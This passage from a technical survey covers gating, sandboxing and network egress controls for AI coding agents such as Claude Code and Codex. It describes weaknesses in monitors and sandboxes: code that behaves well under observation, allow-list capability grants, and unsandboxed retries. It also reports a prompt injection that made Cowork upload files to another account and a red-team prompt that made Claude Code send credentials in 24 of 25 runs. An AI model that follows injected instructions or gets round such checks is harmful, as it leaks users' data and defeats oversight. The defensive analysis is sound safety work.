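| Conversation and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% | 46.2% | 100% |
| Conversation and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% | 0% | 4.2% |

Both kinds of evidence reduced harm. The gap between 3.9 and 7.8 percent is only four tasks and may be due to chance. Only observed effects reduced false blocks, from 61.8 to 1.0 percent of the twins.

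Predictions did not help with compiled twins because the model could not read the programs. More surprisingly, the reviewer also blocked nearly half of the twins whose tool was a short, readable script. A better prediction method might help with scripts, but it could do little about programs whose code is unavailable.

The reviewer needed hardly any context on these tasks when it could see a command's observed effects. When it received only the command and the record of those effects, 1.0 percent of the dangerous tasks ended in harm and it blocked no twins. It would still need the conversation for tasks in which the same effect may be right or wrong depending on the request.

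The quality of the record also matters. When Wu and colleagues left out the changed lines, harm rose from 7.8 to 13.7 percent, because the record then showed an overwritten file only as a file whose size had changed. With the record, a weaker reviewer model blocked 4.9 percent of twins instead of 53.9 percent, but harm did not fall (33.3 percent with the record, 25.5 percent without it).

In one dangerous task, a user asks for a database migration, and the project's migration command also drops three tables. Auto mode allowed the command. CAPER's record showed the database file shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the reviewer blocked the command because it would probably lose data. The agent then backed up the database and ran only the migration script. The reviewer was right here, but some legitimate migrations also make a database smaller.

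### Time and cost

The trial run adds about half a second to an allowed command and 1.5 seconds to a blocked one, mostly from taking and restoring snapshots. Recording system calls adds a median of 14 milliseconds.

The reviewer takes much longer, with a median of 3.2 seconds per decision. The record hardly changed this median, but the slowest 5% of decisions took more than 6.4 seconds with it, down from 11.4. A SABER task has about ten commands, so review adds roughly half a minute per task. The record raised the total cost per task, including the agent, by about $0.002, to $0.019. A team that already pays for a model to review every command would therefore pay little more for a trial run, if its agents work in containers.

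### Leaving the judgment to the agent or the user

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* presents YoloFS, a file system that also records changes before they become permanent but has no separate reviewer. It stores an agent's file changes in a staging area and takes a snapshot after every command. The agent sees a summary of what changed and can return to any earlier snapshot, but it cannot apply changes to the real files. At the end of the session, the user reviews the remaining changes and decides whether to apply them.

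Reading a secret cannot be undone, so YoloFS can stop a program that tries to open a protected file and ask the user first. The prompt shows the file and the operation, and the user's answer can apply to that file no matter which command opens it later. On 112 routine tasks, Claude Code needed the user's input 0.4 times per task with YoloFS and 0.9 times without it, and completed almost all the tasks either way.

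In a test of 11 tasks whose commands had hidden destructive effects, Claude Code noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, it saw the changes but treated them as part of the task. For instance, it accepted as normal that an installer had replaced two settings files. The changes were still in the staging area, where a user could have rejected them. The projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so unexpected changes were probably easier to notice than in a real project.

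Wu and colleagues' larger test shows how much this arrangement depends on the agent choosing to go back to an earlier snapshot. On the 102 dangerous paired tasks, the agent did so in 66 runs, 3 of which ended in harm. Of the 36 runs where it didn't, 33 ended in harm. The agent safely completed 22.5 percent of the tasks, compared with 60.8 percent under CAPER, which undoes only the blocked command and explains why it was blocked.

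This comparison is somewhat unfair to YoloFS. Wu and colleagues scored the files in the staging area, before the user's final review could have caught anything. Their version also blocked nothing, so it lacked the questions about protected files.

Horowitz and Heer designed ShellVis for people who write scripts themselves. Each time the user saves a script, ShellVis runs it over an overlay and shows what each line printed and which files it changed. In their example, a user wants to sort photos into yearly folders but forgets to create the folders. The move command then renames each photo to the bare year, so photos from the same year overwrite one another. The user sees this next to the faulty line and adds a command to create the folders, while the real photos remain intact.

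Seven people with at least a year of shell experience tried ShellVis, and all found the overlay helpful. The tasks were simple, and the study did not measure how many mistakes ShellVis prevented. The prototype is also unsuitable for general use, because on macOS a script that uses a file's full path can still change the original file.

### Judging a trial run by fixed rules

A gate can also apply fixed rules to the record instead of asking a language model. Google DeepMind's *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) translates system calls into 11 kinds of action, such as copying or uploading a file, and checks them against a policy written in the proof-checking language Lean.

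Tether also keeps sensitivity labels on files between commands. Suppose an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential inventory over it, and runs the same upload command again. Tether allows the first upload and refuses the second, because the report received the inventory's label during the copy.

Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded agent sessions from two benchmarks. Tether stopped all 344 harmful sessions and wrongly interrupted 4.7 percent of the 1,590 harmless ones. Auto mode stopped 91.6 percent of the same harmful sessions and interrupted 9.7 percent of the harmless ones. These figures cover only sessions in which Tether could trace and model every action. The researchers refined the policy on benchmark recordings, so results on new work may be worse.

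Fixed rules make the verdict predictable, but they can't determine whether a permitted change is good. An agent can add malicious code to a file it is allowed to edit without breaking any rule about data flow. Tether also has to treat a program as using everything it reads. A search through the whole disk opens secret files even if it prints nothing from them, and this caused 17 of the 74 false alarms.

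### Effects that a rollback cannot undo

Restoring a snapshot does not undo a request that has already reached a server. *DeltaBox* (2026) describes a sandbox that, according to Rashidi, can save and restore an agent's state in a few milliseconds. The sandbox undoes nothing on remote services, but it repeats requests that are safe to repeat, such as package downloads. Reversing a write to a remote database requires the service to cooperate, the software to delay the write until someone approves it, or a second action to compensate for the first. *Cordon* (2026) describes a system for undoing agents' actions. If an action goes through a channel that the system cannot reverse, the system either blocks the action or records it as unrecoverable.

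CAPER avoids the problem by disabling the network during the run. If a command tries to connect, the reviewer still learns the destination, which process made the attempt and which files that process had read. Some SABER tasks supply fixed replies from imitation services, and CAPER marks these replies as simulated. For real use, Wu and colleagues suggest sending all traffic to a proxy, a program that passes messages between a computer and the network. It would record each request and answer with a placeholder.

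These measures let a gate detect attempted network access without letting any data out, but they also prevent commands from completing work that needs the network. If an agent runs `git push` in CAPER's disconnected container, the push fails, and an "allow" verdict only keeps the result of the failed run. To carry out the push, the gate would have to run the command again with a connection, and the reviewer would not have judged that second run.

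Horowitz and Heer explain that a trial run cannot simulate requests to arbitrary servers, because nobody can predict in general how those servers will respond. If a script downloads its settings and then acts on them, a trial with placeholder settings shows only how it behaves with those settings. For ShellVis, which does not yet restrict the network, Horowitz and Heer propose, but have not tested, pausing the script and showing the user the request. The user could approve it, stop the script, or type in the expected reply so that the trial can continue.

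Wu and colleagues also consider allowing connections to approved sites, such as package registries. A rollback removes whatever such a site returns, because it arrives in the container. But a rollback can't undo the request, which may contain data from the user's machine.

Tether's proxy holds each outgoing request while the gate checks everything the command has done so far. If the policy permits the request, the proxy forwards it, and the program receives a real reply and continues in the same run. For commands that need the network, this works better than a disconnected trial. But if the program breaks the policy afterward, Tether can discard its file changes but can't undo requests already sent. The prototype can read encrypted web traffic only when the destination is one of its own imitation servers.

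### One run shows one behavior

A program may act differently depending on the time, a random number or the machine it runs on, and a trial run shows only one of these behaviors. In CAPER, this is a bigger problem for programs that the command leaves behind than for the command itself, because CAPER keeps the run that the reviewer judged. A build script that did nothing wrong in the trial may later run on a company's server, where no gate monitors it.

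CAPER's reviewer has instructions to look for such deferred effects and not to treat the absence of an observed network or credential effect as proof that a command is safe. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could write code that behaves well under observation, or spread a harmful change over several commands that each look harmless. Neither benchmark includes an attacker who adapts to CAPER, so the low harm rates apply to tools that do not try to evade it.

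Some commands also have no final state to judge. For example, an agent may start a web server that should keep running while the agent tests a page. CAPER stops each trial after a time limit and tells the reviewer that the run was incomplete. Tether keeps background processes paused until it reaches a verdict, but it stops tracing when the main command ends, so a cautious policy has to refuse them.

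## Operating-system sandboxes

An operating-system sandbox restricts which files and connections a command may use, without needing a reviewer to judge a record of the command's effects, as a trial run does. The agent's software sets the limits, and the kernel enforces them for as long as the command runs. The limits also apply to a web server that an agent leaves running in the background, which a trial run cannot easily handle.

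### Why the wording of a command does not matter

A program can reach the disk or the network only through system calls. Suppose a command tries to change a settings file in the user's home directory. The command line may name the file directly, take its name from a variable, or start a compiled program that contains the name. In every case, some process must make a system call to open the file for writing. The shell has finished its expansions by then, so the kernel does not have to parse the command. It finds the file that the call refers to and checks whether the process may write to it.

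An analyzer had to return "unknown" for `./summarize`, the program at the end of the three-line script, because no specification described it. But in a sandbox without network access, the program cannot upload the contact list, whatever its code contains. Rice's theorem is not an obstacle because the kernel blocks actions as they occur instead of predicting them.

The limits must also cover the programs that a command starts, such as Git hooks or the recipes in a Makefile. On Linux, each new process inherits the limits of the process that created it and keeps them when it loads another program. OpenAI says that in Codex, every descendant process inherits the same constraints.

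Landlock is a Linux feature that lets a process permanently restrict itself. A restricted process can add layers of rules, up to 16, but can never remove one (Salaün, *Landlock*, 2026). The kernel grants access to a file only if every layer and the usual file permissions allow it. Some programs, such as those that grant administrative rights, normally run with more privileges than the user who starts them. Before an ordinary process can use Landlock, it must give up the ability to gain privileges by running such programs, both for itself and for its descendants.

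Programs that were already running do not inherit the sandbox's restrictions. If a sandboxed command sends a request to a service outside the sandbox, the service acts with its own permissions. A sandbox therefore also has to limit the local channels programs use to contact each other, and recent versions of Landlock can restrict several of these.

### What each mechanism can refuse

Linux has no single sandbox feature, so agents' software combines several.

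A namespace gives a group of processes what appears to be its own copy of a system-wide resource, as Linux man-pages' *namespaces(7)* explains. Claude Code on Linux runs each sandboxed command in a network namespace that has no connection to the user's network. A program there can still try to connect, but it has no direct route to any server. To restrict file access, Claude Code and Codex both use bubblewrap, which can run a command with most folders read-only.

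A seccomp filter is a small program that the kernel runs at each system call. The filter receives the call's identifying number and its arguments. It can let the call proceed, make it fail, log it, stop the calling program, or pass the decision to a supervising program.

A filter can read arguments that are plain numbers, but it cannot follow pointers, which give the location of data in the program's memory. The general type of a network connection is a plain number, so a filter can refuse all new internet connections. Server addresses and file names are passed as pointers, so a filter can't allow one server or file and refuse another.

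This restriction prevents a time-of-check to time-of-use problem, in which another part of the program changes the memory after the filter has approved the call. A supervising program can read the memory, but it must copy the data before it decides. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* states that "system call filtering isn't a sandbox" and recommends it as one component of a sandbox, mainly to reduce how much of the kernel a program can reach.

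Landlock fills part of this gap. Its rules apply to a folder and everything below it, and distinguish actions such as reading, writing, creating and deleting. Its network rules cover only port numbers, which indicate the type of service, so a rule that permits the usual port for encrypted web traffic permits it to every server. Landlock also cannot yet restrict some file operations, including changes to a file's permissions or owner. Its rules don't affect files that a process opened before the restrictions began.

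On macOS, both agents use Seatbelt, a sandbox built into the system. Codex runs each command under a Seatbelt profile that matches the user's selected mode. Claude Code's profile limits writes to certain folders and blocks most connections. It also blocks Apple Events, messages that one application uses to control another, because they would let a command act through a program outside the sandbox.

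A container combines namespaces with other limits and has its own set of files, but it shares the host's kernel. A virtual machine has its own kernel and runs on simulated hardware under a hypervisor, the software that separates it from the host. MicroVMs, such as Firecracker, are virtual machines stripped down to start quickly. A program in a container or virtual machine can use only the folders and networks that the operator connects to it.

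The table gives an example of what each mechanism can refuse, and of two actions that it cannot tell apart.

| Mechanism | Something it can refuse | Two actions it treats alike |
|---|---|---|
| Namespaces | Any direct connection to the user's network | A useful and a harmful edit to the same writable file |
| Seccomp | All new internet connections | Connections of the same type to two different servers |
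| Landlock | Writes outside the project | Connections to two servers on the same port |
| Seatbelt | Messages that control other applications | Deleting an old build folder and deleting the source code beside it |
| Container | Access to folders that the operator has not connected | A correct and a malicious change to the project |
| Virtual machine | Direct use of the host's kernel | A wanted and an unwanted push over the same permitted connection |

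Several of these pairs arise because the mechanisms control which resources a process can use but have no information about the user's request. AppArmor had the same weakness in Jing's tests.

### What a permitted request means to a server

Suppose one Git command downloads the latest version of a project and another deletes a branch on the same server. Both make system calls to open a connection, send data and receive data. A system-call filter can block both commands by refusing the connection, but if it allows the connection, it can't tell them apart. The data is in memory that the filter can't read, and Git has usually encrypted it before making the system call.

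Even reading the bytes of a network request would not always show whether it is harmful, because the server's programmers decide what each request does. The kernel can therefore block all of a command's network requests, but it can't allow only the harmless ones. Finer control requires software, such as a proxy, that interprets the traffic or restricts it to approved destinations.

### How Claude Code and Codex combine sandboxes and rules

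Codex's sandbox is on by default, while Claude Code's is off until a user or administrator enables it. The table compares the two sandboxes, based on Anthropic's sandbox manual and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. MCP servers are programs that give an agent extra tools through a shared protocol. Hooks are scripts that Claude Code itself starts at certain points in a session.

| | Claude Code's sandbox | Codex's usual mode |
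|---|---|---|
| Default state | Off | On |
| Writes | Working folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user adds | Workspace, including temporary folders |
| Network | No host until someone approves it | Off |
| Programs used on Linux | Bubblewrap, with an optional seccomp filter | Bubblewrap and seccomp |
| Outside this boundary | File and web tools, MCP servers, hooks | App connectors, MCP servers, browser and computer use |

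Codex also has a read-only mode and a mode without a sandbox. OpenAI's own configuration requires Codex to run in either the read-only or the workspace-writing mode.

By default, Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read almost the whole computer, including files that hold passwords. Anthropic therefore considers file and network limits equally necessary. A command could send out a key it had read if there were no network limits, or change settings and so gain network access later if there were no file limits.

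When Claude Code's sandbox is on, its auto-allow mode runs most sandboxed commands without asking. The gate no longer needs to determine everything a build script might do, because the operating system limits the damage. Command rules still handle distinctions the sandbox cannot make. Deny rules block matching commands, and a rule that asks about `git push` still prompts the user. Commands that Claude Code recognizes as deleting critical folders also go through the normal permission check. A user who wants to review every command can keep the regular prompts and use the sandbox as a second safeguard.

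Claude Code lets users list patterns for commands that should run outside the sandbox because they don't work inside it. A line leaves the sandbox only if every command in it matches. If a script starts a listed tool internally, the pattern does not match and the script stays inside. A missed match may therefore make a command fail, but it does not silently remove protection, as it can with a denylist. An overly broad pattern is still dangerous, because it gives the matching tool the user's full access.

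#### When a command needs more access

If a build fails in the sandbox because it needs to write to a folder outside the project, the model in Claude Code can propose rerunning the command without the sandbox. The user decides whether to allow this in manual mode, and the classifier decides in auto mode. If the user has turned off permission checks, the retry normally runs without a prompt. An allow rule that matches the command also approves the retry, even if the user wrote the rule only to avoid prompts inside the sandbox. Users can disable these retries, and then only commands on the exclusion list can run outside the sandbox while it is running.

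Where possible, Anthropic recommends allowing access to the one folder or host that a tool needs instead of running the command outside the sandbox. The command then keeps its other limits. Outside the sandbox, a command that needs only one folder can write to all of the user's other folders too.

Codex asks for approval when a command would write outside the workspace or use the network. The request goes to the user unless Auto-review is on. Auto-review's policy is to refuse critical-risk actions and allow high-risk ones only with enough authorization from the user. If the review fails or times out, the action does not run. Users can also turn off approval requests but keep the sandbox, and Codex then does what it can within the sandbox's limits.

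The products also respond differently when the sandbox cannot start. By default, Claude Code then runs commands without one, for example when the bubblewrap package is missing on Linux, though administrators can make it exit instead. When bubblewrap is missing, Codex warns the user and falls back to a bundled substitute, according to OpenAI's *Sandbox*. OpenAI also states that on macOS, under Codex's newer permission profiles, Codex does not run a command if the system can't enforce the selected profile.

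#### Putting the whole agent inside

A sandbox that covers only shell commands does not restrict the agent's own tools. In Claude Code, a rule that stops sandboxed commands from reading a file does not apply to the built-in file-reading tool, which follows separate permission rules. Anthropic therefore advises users who turn off permission checks to run the entire agent inside a container, a virtual machine or its standalone sandbox program. This also restricts the file tools, hooks and local MCP servers.

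The first version of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, ran inside a virtual machine, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*. The machine could access only the folder the user had chosen and a folder of Claude's settings, and the user's stored credentials stayed outside. No component could let a command run outside the virtual machine. In Claude Code, by contrast, a program outside the sandbox decides whether to sandbox each command, so a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user can cause a command to run unsandboxed.

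With this design, if the virtual machine failed to start, the agent could not respond at all, even to help fix the problem. Anthropic therefore moved the part that runs the model out of the virtual machine and kept code execution inside. It also moved local MCP servers out, because some of them need to work with programs on the user's computer.

OpenAI uses a different arrangement for Codex tasks that run on its own servers. Each task runs in a container and has two phases. During setup, the container has network access and any passwords or keys the user has configured. OpenAI removes these secrets before the second phase, when the agent starts working, so no command the agent writes can leak them. The agent is also offline by default.

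### Fewer permission prompts

In *Beyond permission prompts* (October 2025), Anthropic reported that sandboxing had reduced permission prompts by 84 percent in internal use.

Showing people fewer prompts could do more than save time. In Anthropic's coding study, testers who had already seen many prompts refused fewer of the planted dangerous commands. If frequent prompts cause some of that drop in refusals, people who see fewer prompts may read each one more carefully.

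The figure measures how often users were interrupted and doesn't cover accidents. It comes from Anthropic's own employees, whose projects and settings may differ from those of other users. Some of the missing prompts would have let the user refuse a command that damages the project itself. In auto-allow mode, a shell command can change files in the workspace without a prompt, even when Claude Code would ask before making the same change with its editing tool.

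### ParseGap's measurements

Li measured what Codex's sandbox prevents without command rules. The test used three of ParseGap's suites: 33 commands from public vulnerability reports, 55 uses of inspection tools that write files or start programs, and 28 changes to files in the workspace. The table compares how many commands Codex's checker approved under the read-only allowlist with how many made lasting file changes inside each sandbox.

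| Suite | Approved by the checker | Lasting changes, read-only sandbox | Lasting changes, workspace-writing sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability reports (33) | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| Inspection tools (55) | 39 | 0 | 4 |
| Workspace changes (28) | 15 | 0 | 20 |

The read-only sandbox prevented every lasting change, including those from the 39 inspection commands that the checker approved. It did not need a specification of each tool's options, because the kernel blocked the writes directly.

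In the workspace-writing mode, the 20 changes in the last row were ordinary edits and deletions that this mode permits by design. The suite's other eight cases tried to change Git's own data, and the sandbox blocked all of them. Li also ran 968 attack cases in this mode. Codex's built-in classifier of dangerous commands marked 954 of them as safe, but none made a lasting change in the folders that Li monitored outside the workspace.

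These results are strong evidence that the sandbox compensates for mistakes in reading commands, but weaker evidence about attacks on the sandbox itself, because Li built the suites to test checkers. The sandbox measurements also count only lasting file changes, so they don't cover data sent out or programs that started but changed nothing.

Li also confirmed that an approval rule could switch the sandbox off, as OpenAI documents. Li concludes that approving a command should never loosen its sandbox. Whether a command may run and what it may access are separate decisions, and a gate that decides both with one text match loses the sandbox as a second safeguard when the match is wrong. If a user approves a search tool, it should still run in a read-only sandbox, because searching only requires read access.

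### Remaining limits

#### Flaws in the kernel and the software around it

Process sandboxes and containers depend on the host's kernel, so a kernel flaw can let a program exceed its limits. Landlock's manual lists four corrected errors, one of which could, in unusual setups, have given a program more access than its rules allowed. Older kernels also lack some of Landlock's restrictions. Salaün recommends that software apply whatever restrictions the running kernel supports, so the same program can be more tightly confined on one computer than on another.

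A virtual machine reduces this dependence, because a flaw in its own kernel does not by itself give access to the host. But the software that handles its connections to the outside can still fail. Anthropic reports that the hypervisor, seccomp and gVisor (a layer between a container's programs and the host's kernel) have been dependable, while a component it wrote failed. This is one company's experience, but outsiders have also tested older components far more.

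A sandbox can also start too late. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws that let a project's files run code before the user had agreed to trust the folder. It fixed them by making the software wait for the user's agreement before reading the project's settings.

#### Files that other programs later trust

A sandbox does not prevent an agent's edits from having effects after the sandboxed command ends. OpenAI warns that an agent may change a script, build step or startup file inside the sandbox, and another tool or user may later run it outside. The kernel correctly allowed the original write, and the later program has its own, wider permissions.

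Both products therefore make some files read-only inside otherwise writable folders. Codex protects Git's data and its own settings. Claude Code protects its settings, Git's hooks and configuration, shell startup files and the settings of common code editors. Users can exempt one of these paths only by turning off all of Claude Code's file restrictions.

Sandbox coverage can vary by operating system. On macOS, Anthropic's standalone sandbox program checks protected paths whenever a command tries to write. On Linux, it lists those paths once at launch, so the list doesn't cover a repository that the agent creates later. Anthropic advises users to review writable files after an unattended session.

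No fixed list can protect the source code, because the agent's job is to edit it. If an agent adds a harmful function to a program and the user runs the program the next day, the sandbox does not restrict that run. The remedy is to review the changes before anyone uses them.

#### Compatibility

Many development tools need more access than a sandbox allows. Docker does not work inside Claude Code's sandbox. On macOS, Git cannot connect over SSH, even when the user has approved the server. Most database clients cannot connect because they do not use the proxy. On Ubuntu 24.04 and later, the default security policy may stop bubblewrap from creating the namespaces it needs until an administrator adds an exception.

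Windows is harder to sandbox. OpenAI says it has no ready-made equivalent of Seatbelt or bubblewrap, so the company built its own sandbox for Codex. Claude Code's sandbox doesn't run directly on Windows and requires Microsoft's Windows Subsystem for Linux.

Such failures affect security as well as convenience, because users often respond by adding exceptions. Someone who excludes every Docker command from the sandbox to complete one build also gives later Docker commands full access. Even without exceptions, restrictions can reduce an agent's success, as they did in Davidovich and colleagues' tests.

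#### Speed and visibility

Stronger isolation generally takes longer to start. Anthropic says Claude Code's sandbox adds little delay. A container has to start before it can run commands, and a full virtual machine has to boot. The delay matters more for an agent that needs a new environment for each command than for one that reuses the same environment.

A virtual machine can also hide an agent's activity from a company's security staff. Many companies run software on employees' computers that watches for suspicious programs and file changes. Anthropic's business customers found that this software could not look inside Cowork's virtual machine. Administrators can retrieve activity records only after the fact, too late to stop an attack in progress.

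## Control of outgoing network traffic

A sandbox can cut a command off from the network entirely, but coding agents often need a connection. Davidovich and colleagues gave their agents 89 tasks, and the official solutions to 36 of them fetch something from the internet. Egress control lets some outgoing traffic through and blocks the rest while the command runs. Like the sandbox's other limits, its rules cover every program that the command starts.

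*SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) describes two boundaries around a sandboxed agent. One protects the user's machine. The other, between the sandbox and the internet, protects the data inside the sandbox and outsiders whom the agent might harm. A sandbox that protects the machine can still leak data to the internet.

### The path of one request

Suppose a build script downloads a library from `https://packages.example.org/lib/1.4`. The table lists what a controller could observe at each point in the request. TLS is the encryption used for web addresses that begin with "https".

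| Point | What happens | What a controller can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Name lookup | The Domain Name System (DNS) translates `packages.example.org` into a numeric address | The name |
| Proxy | The download tool asks the proxy for a connection to that name | The name and port that the tool gives |
| Firewall | The proxy connects to the numeric address | The address, the port, and the timing and amount of data |
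| Encrypted connection | The tool and the server exchange data under TLS | The timing and amount of data |
| Server | The server decrypts the request and acts on it | The whole request and its effect |

Encryption hides the rest of the web address (`/lib/1.4`), the type of request, any password or key, and the content until the request reaches the server. A proxy that only passes the data along can't tell a download from an upload, except by guessing from how much data flows each way.

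In Claude Code, the proxy runs outside the sandbox, checks each domain name against the user's list, and then looks it up. This order matters because a lookup also sends information outside, so a sandbox that blocks connections but answers lookups for any name still lets some information out.

An inspecting proxy decrypts the tool's traffic, examines the request, and opens a second encrypted connection to the server. This works only if the tool trusts a certificate that the proxy's operator has installed. Because the proxy handles every password and file in the traffic, a flaw in it could expose them.

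### Four levels of control

| Control | What it can distinguish | Two things it treats alike |
|---|---|---|
| No network | Nothing, since it blocks all traffic | A useful download and a leak |
| Rules by address | Servers at different numeric addresses | Two services that share an address |
| Rules by domain | Services with different names | Two accounts on one service |
| Inspection of decrypted requests | Types of request, paths, credentials and content | Two similar requests that the server handles differently |

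Network rules based on addresses are hard to maintain because outside services change their addresses. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for running agents on the container-management system Kubernetes, therefore rejects such rules for outside services. It blocks all traffic by default and permits only a short list of domain names. Most of its sandboxes have no internet access, and a task that needs it must go through an inspecting proxy and an approval step. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes agents used in healthcare, reports the same difficulty. Operators there must update the rules periodically or use a controller that follows DNS.

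Domain-based rules avoid this upkeep, but they rely on a name that the program supplies. Anthropic warns that because Claude Code's proxy does not decrypt traffic by default, code in the sandbox may be able to give a permitted name but connect to a different host. It recommends a proxy that inspects traffic for users who need stronger guarantees.

The owner of a domain can also point its name at an address on the user's own machine or network. Claude Code's proxy therefore refuses to connect to a permitted name if it resolves only to local addresses, such as the one from which programs on a cloud server obtain credentials. Before version 2.1.284, the proxy connected to whatever address the name resolved to. It still allows names that resolve to addresses on private company networks, since developers often need internal servers.

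Codex's proxy also blocks private addresses unless the user makes an exception. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, this check reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it, because the name may resolve to a different address when the connection opens. This is another time-of-check to time-of-use problem, which the software could remove only by connecting to the exact address it had checked.

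Claude Code's sandbox also blocks traffic that can't go through the proxy, including `ping` and HTTP/3, the newest version of the web protocol, even when the host is permitted.

Inspection gives the controller the most information, but someone still has to write rules for handling what it finds. An experimental Claude Code setting decrypts traffic so that the proxy can insert credentials, but it does not filter content. An inspecting proxy also can't interpret data that a program encrypted before putting it into the request.

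### Permitted destinations and prohibited effects

If a rule allows the domain of a code-hosting site such as GitHub, it allows users to download and upload files, delete branches, and publish web pages. Many such services let anyone create an account, so the rule does not control who receives an upload.

In May 2026, Anthropic described a failure of this kind of control in Claude Cowork. The virtual machine's list of permitted domains included Anthropic's own service, which the product needs to function. An outside report showed that hidden instructions in a workspace file could lead Claude to upload other files to that service under someone else's account. The virtual machine worked as designed, and the proxy let the files through because their destination was on the list.

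The failure occurred in the proxy Anthropic had built to enforce its list of permitted domains. Anthropic concluded that such a list is better understood as a "capability grant" than as a filter on destinations, because each entry gives access to every function the domain offers. To fix the problem, it added another proxy inside the virtual machine, which inspects traffic to Anthropic's service and passes only requests that carry the virtual machine's own session token. This proxy runs inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers cannot distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's.

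Anthropic also describes an internal exercise from February 2026, in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine setup work. One step was to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 repetitions. Because the instruction came from the user, a classifier that detects departures from the user's wishes had nothing to flag. Anthropic concludes that only limits on file access and outgoing traffic are reliable in this case.

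Repeating one successful prompt 25 times does not show how often agents leak data. But the two cases call for different controls. A list of allowed domains would have stopped the credentials from being sent if it omitted the outside address, but it would have allowed the Cowork upload, which went to an address that had to be on the list.

Long lists of allowed domains tend to include services with many functions. Davidovich and colleagues used a list of 205 domains adapted from the default for Claude Code on the web. It includes GitHub and every subdomain of Amazon's main cloud domain, where customers can store their own files, but leaves out Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data. When the researchers wrote their own solutions to tasks that needed models from Hugging Face, they found identical copies on GitHub and Amazon's storage, which the list allowed.

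Shorter lists reduce this problem. In *Caging the Agents*, research agents can reach only the model, code and project-tracking services. Operations agents can reach Slack and Telegram instead of the code and project-tracking services. These lists keep an agent from contacting an arbitrary mail server, but a rule that allows a messaging service does not restrict who receives the message.

### Safe request methods

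Every web request begins with a method, which indicates its purpose. GET retrieves a resource, POST submits data for processing, PUT replaces a resource, and DELETE removes one. An inspecting proxy can read the method, so it could allow GET requests and block the rest.

*HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, 2022), the web standard RFC 9110, defines a method as safe if its defined meaning is "essentially read-only", so that the client neither requests nor expects any change on the server. The safe methods are GET, HEAD (which retrieves only information about a page), OPTIONS (which checks what the server supports) and TRACE (which tests the connection).

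This definition covers only what the client requests. A server may do other things in response to a safe request, and under the standard, the client is not responsible for them. For example, most servers log each request, and following an advertisement often results in a charge to the advertiser.

If a web address contains a parameter that selects an unsafe action, such as deleting a page, the standard also requires the server's owner to disable that action for safe methods such as GET. The rule exists because search engines and other automated programs follow links on the assumption that GET is harmless. A proxy can't check whether the owner has complied. As Fielding notes, a server may run a program in response to a GET request, and it doesn't have to reveal how it produces the reply.

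A proxy that permits only safe HTTP methods blocks requests whose method declares a change, but it prevents other changes only to the extent that servers follow the standard. It also doesn't stop leaks, because the URL in a GET request can carry data.

Such a filter also blocks some harmless work. Git's usual web protocol uses POST even to download a project, and many services use POST for long searches. A newer method called QUERY can handle such searches instead. The IETF, which publishes internet standards, defines QUERY as safe even though its requests carry content. An administrator who permits every safe method would therefore also permit one designed to send data to the server.

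OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes a setting that limits Codex's cloud tasks to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS requests. Combined with a short list of allowed domains, this could prevent many accidental changes, since an agent that deletes a remote record by mistake will usually do so with a method that this setting blocks, such as DELETE.

### Limiting what the server will accept

A server has information that a proxy lacks, including what each request will do and who owns the affected data. Many services therefore let users create a credential that permits only certain operations, such as reading one project, and expires after a set time. If an agent's only credential is read-only, the server will refuse to delete a branch no matter how the agent writes the command.

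This protection depends on how precisely the service defines its permissions. It also covers only requests that use the credential. In the Cowork case, a narrower credential for the user's account would not have helped, because the upload used another account.

#### Keeping credentials outside the sandbox

A program that holds a credential can also leak it. The operators in *Caging the Agents* audited their machines and found 12 keys in a shell startup file, along with a settings file that every user of the machine could read. They moved the credentials into a proxy beside each agent. The proxy adds them to outgoing requests, so the agent's container never holds the keys.

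Claude Code's sandbox has an optional version of this. A command receives a placeholder instead of the real credential, and the proxy substitutes the real value when the request goes to a host the user has chosen. If the user chooses no hosts, the proxy does this for every permitted domain. The proxy has to decrypt the traffic to make the substitution.

Requests to Amazon's cloud carry a signature calculated from their contents, so the proxy must sign them again with the real key. It can't re-sign some kinds of upload, so those requests fail.

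Substitution keeps the credential from leaking but doesn't limit what the agent can do with it. If the credential permits deletion, a command can still delete data through the proxy without holding the credential itself. To prevent this, the proxy must also check the requested operation.

#### A proxy for Git

Claude Code on the web runs each session in a sandbox in the cloud and sends all Git traffic through such a proxy. Anthropic describes its steps, which would apply to `git push origin main` as follows:

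1. Git contacts the proxy with a limited credential made for this purpose.
2. The proxy verifies the credential and checks the operation, including whether the push goes to the branch configured for the session.
3. If the push passes, the proxy adds the real GitHub credential and forwards the request.

If the session may push only to a branch called "fix-login", the proxy refuses a push to "main", even if a script or a compiled program started it. A rule that filters by domain would treat pushes to the two branches alike because both go to GitHub. A command gate could distinguish them when the command includes the branch name, but not when Git takes it from the project's settings.

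The proxy can do this because Git has a small, documented set of operations. Every other service would need its own checks. A push to the right branch can still do harm if the new version contains a password or if the server automatically publishes that branch. Anthropic's announcement explains the design but gives no error rates.

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* applies the same idea more broadly. Its agents have no connection to the interface that controls Kubernetes and must request changes through separate tool servers that hold the credentials. A designer can then define exactly which changes these servers offer.

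#### Package mirrors

Installing packages is one of the most common reasons for an agent to use the network. An organization can run a mirror, a server with copies of approved packages, and let the sandbox reach only that. If the mirror accepts no uploads, the agent can install libraries but can't publish packages, which many public registries allow. The mirror does not make a package's code safe, so the sandbox still has to limit what the installation can do.

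### Network settings in Codex and Claude Code

| | Claude Code's sandbox | Codex on the user's machine | Codex in the cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default while the agent works | No host until someone approves it | Off | Off |
| When the user allows more | Opens individual hosts | Opens everything, unless the proxy is also on | Opens a list of domains or everything |
| Limit on request methods | None built in | None among the main domain settings | Optional |

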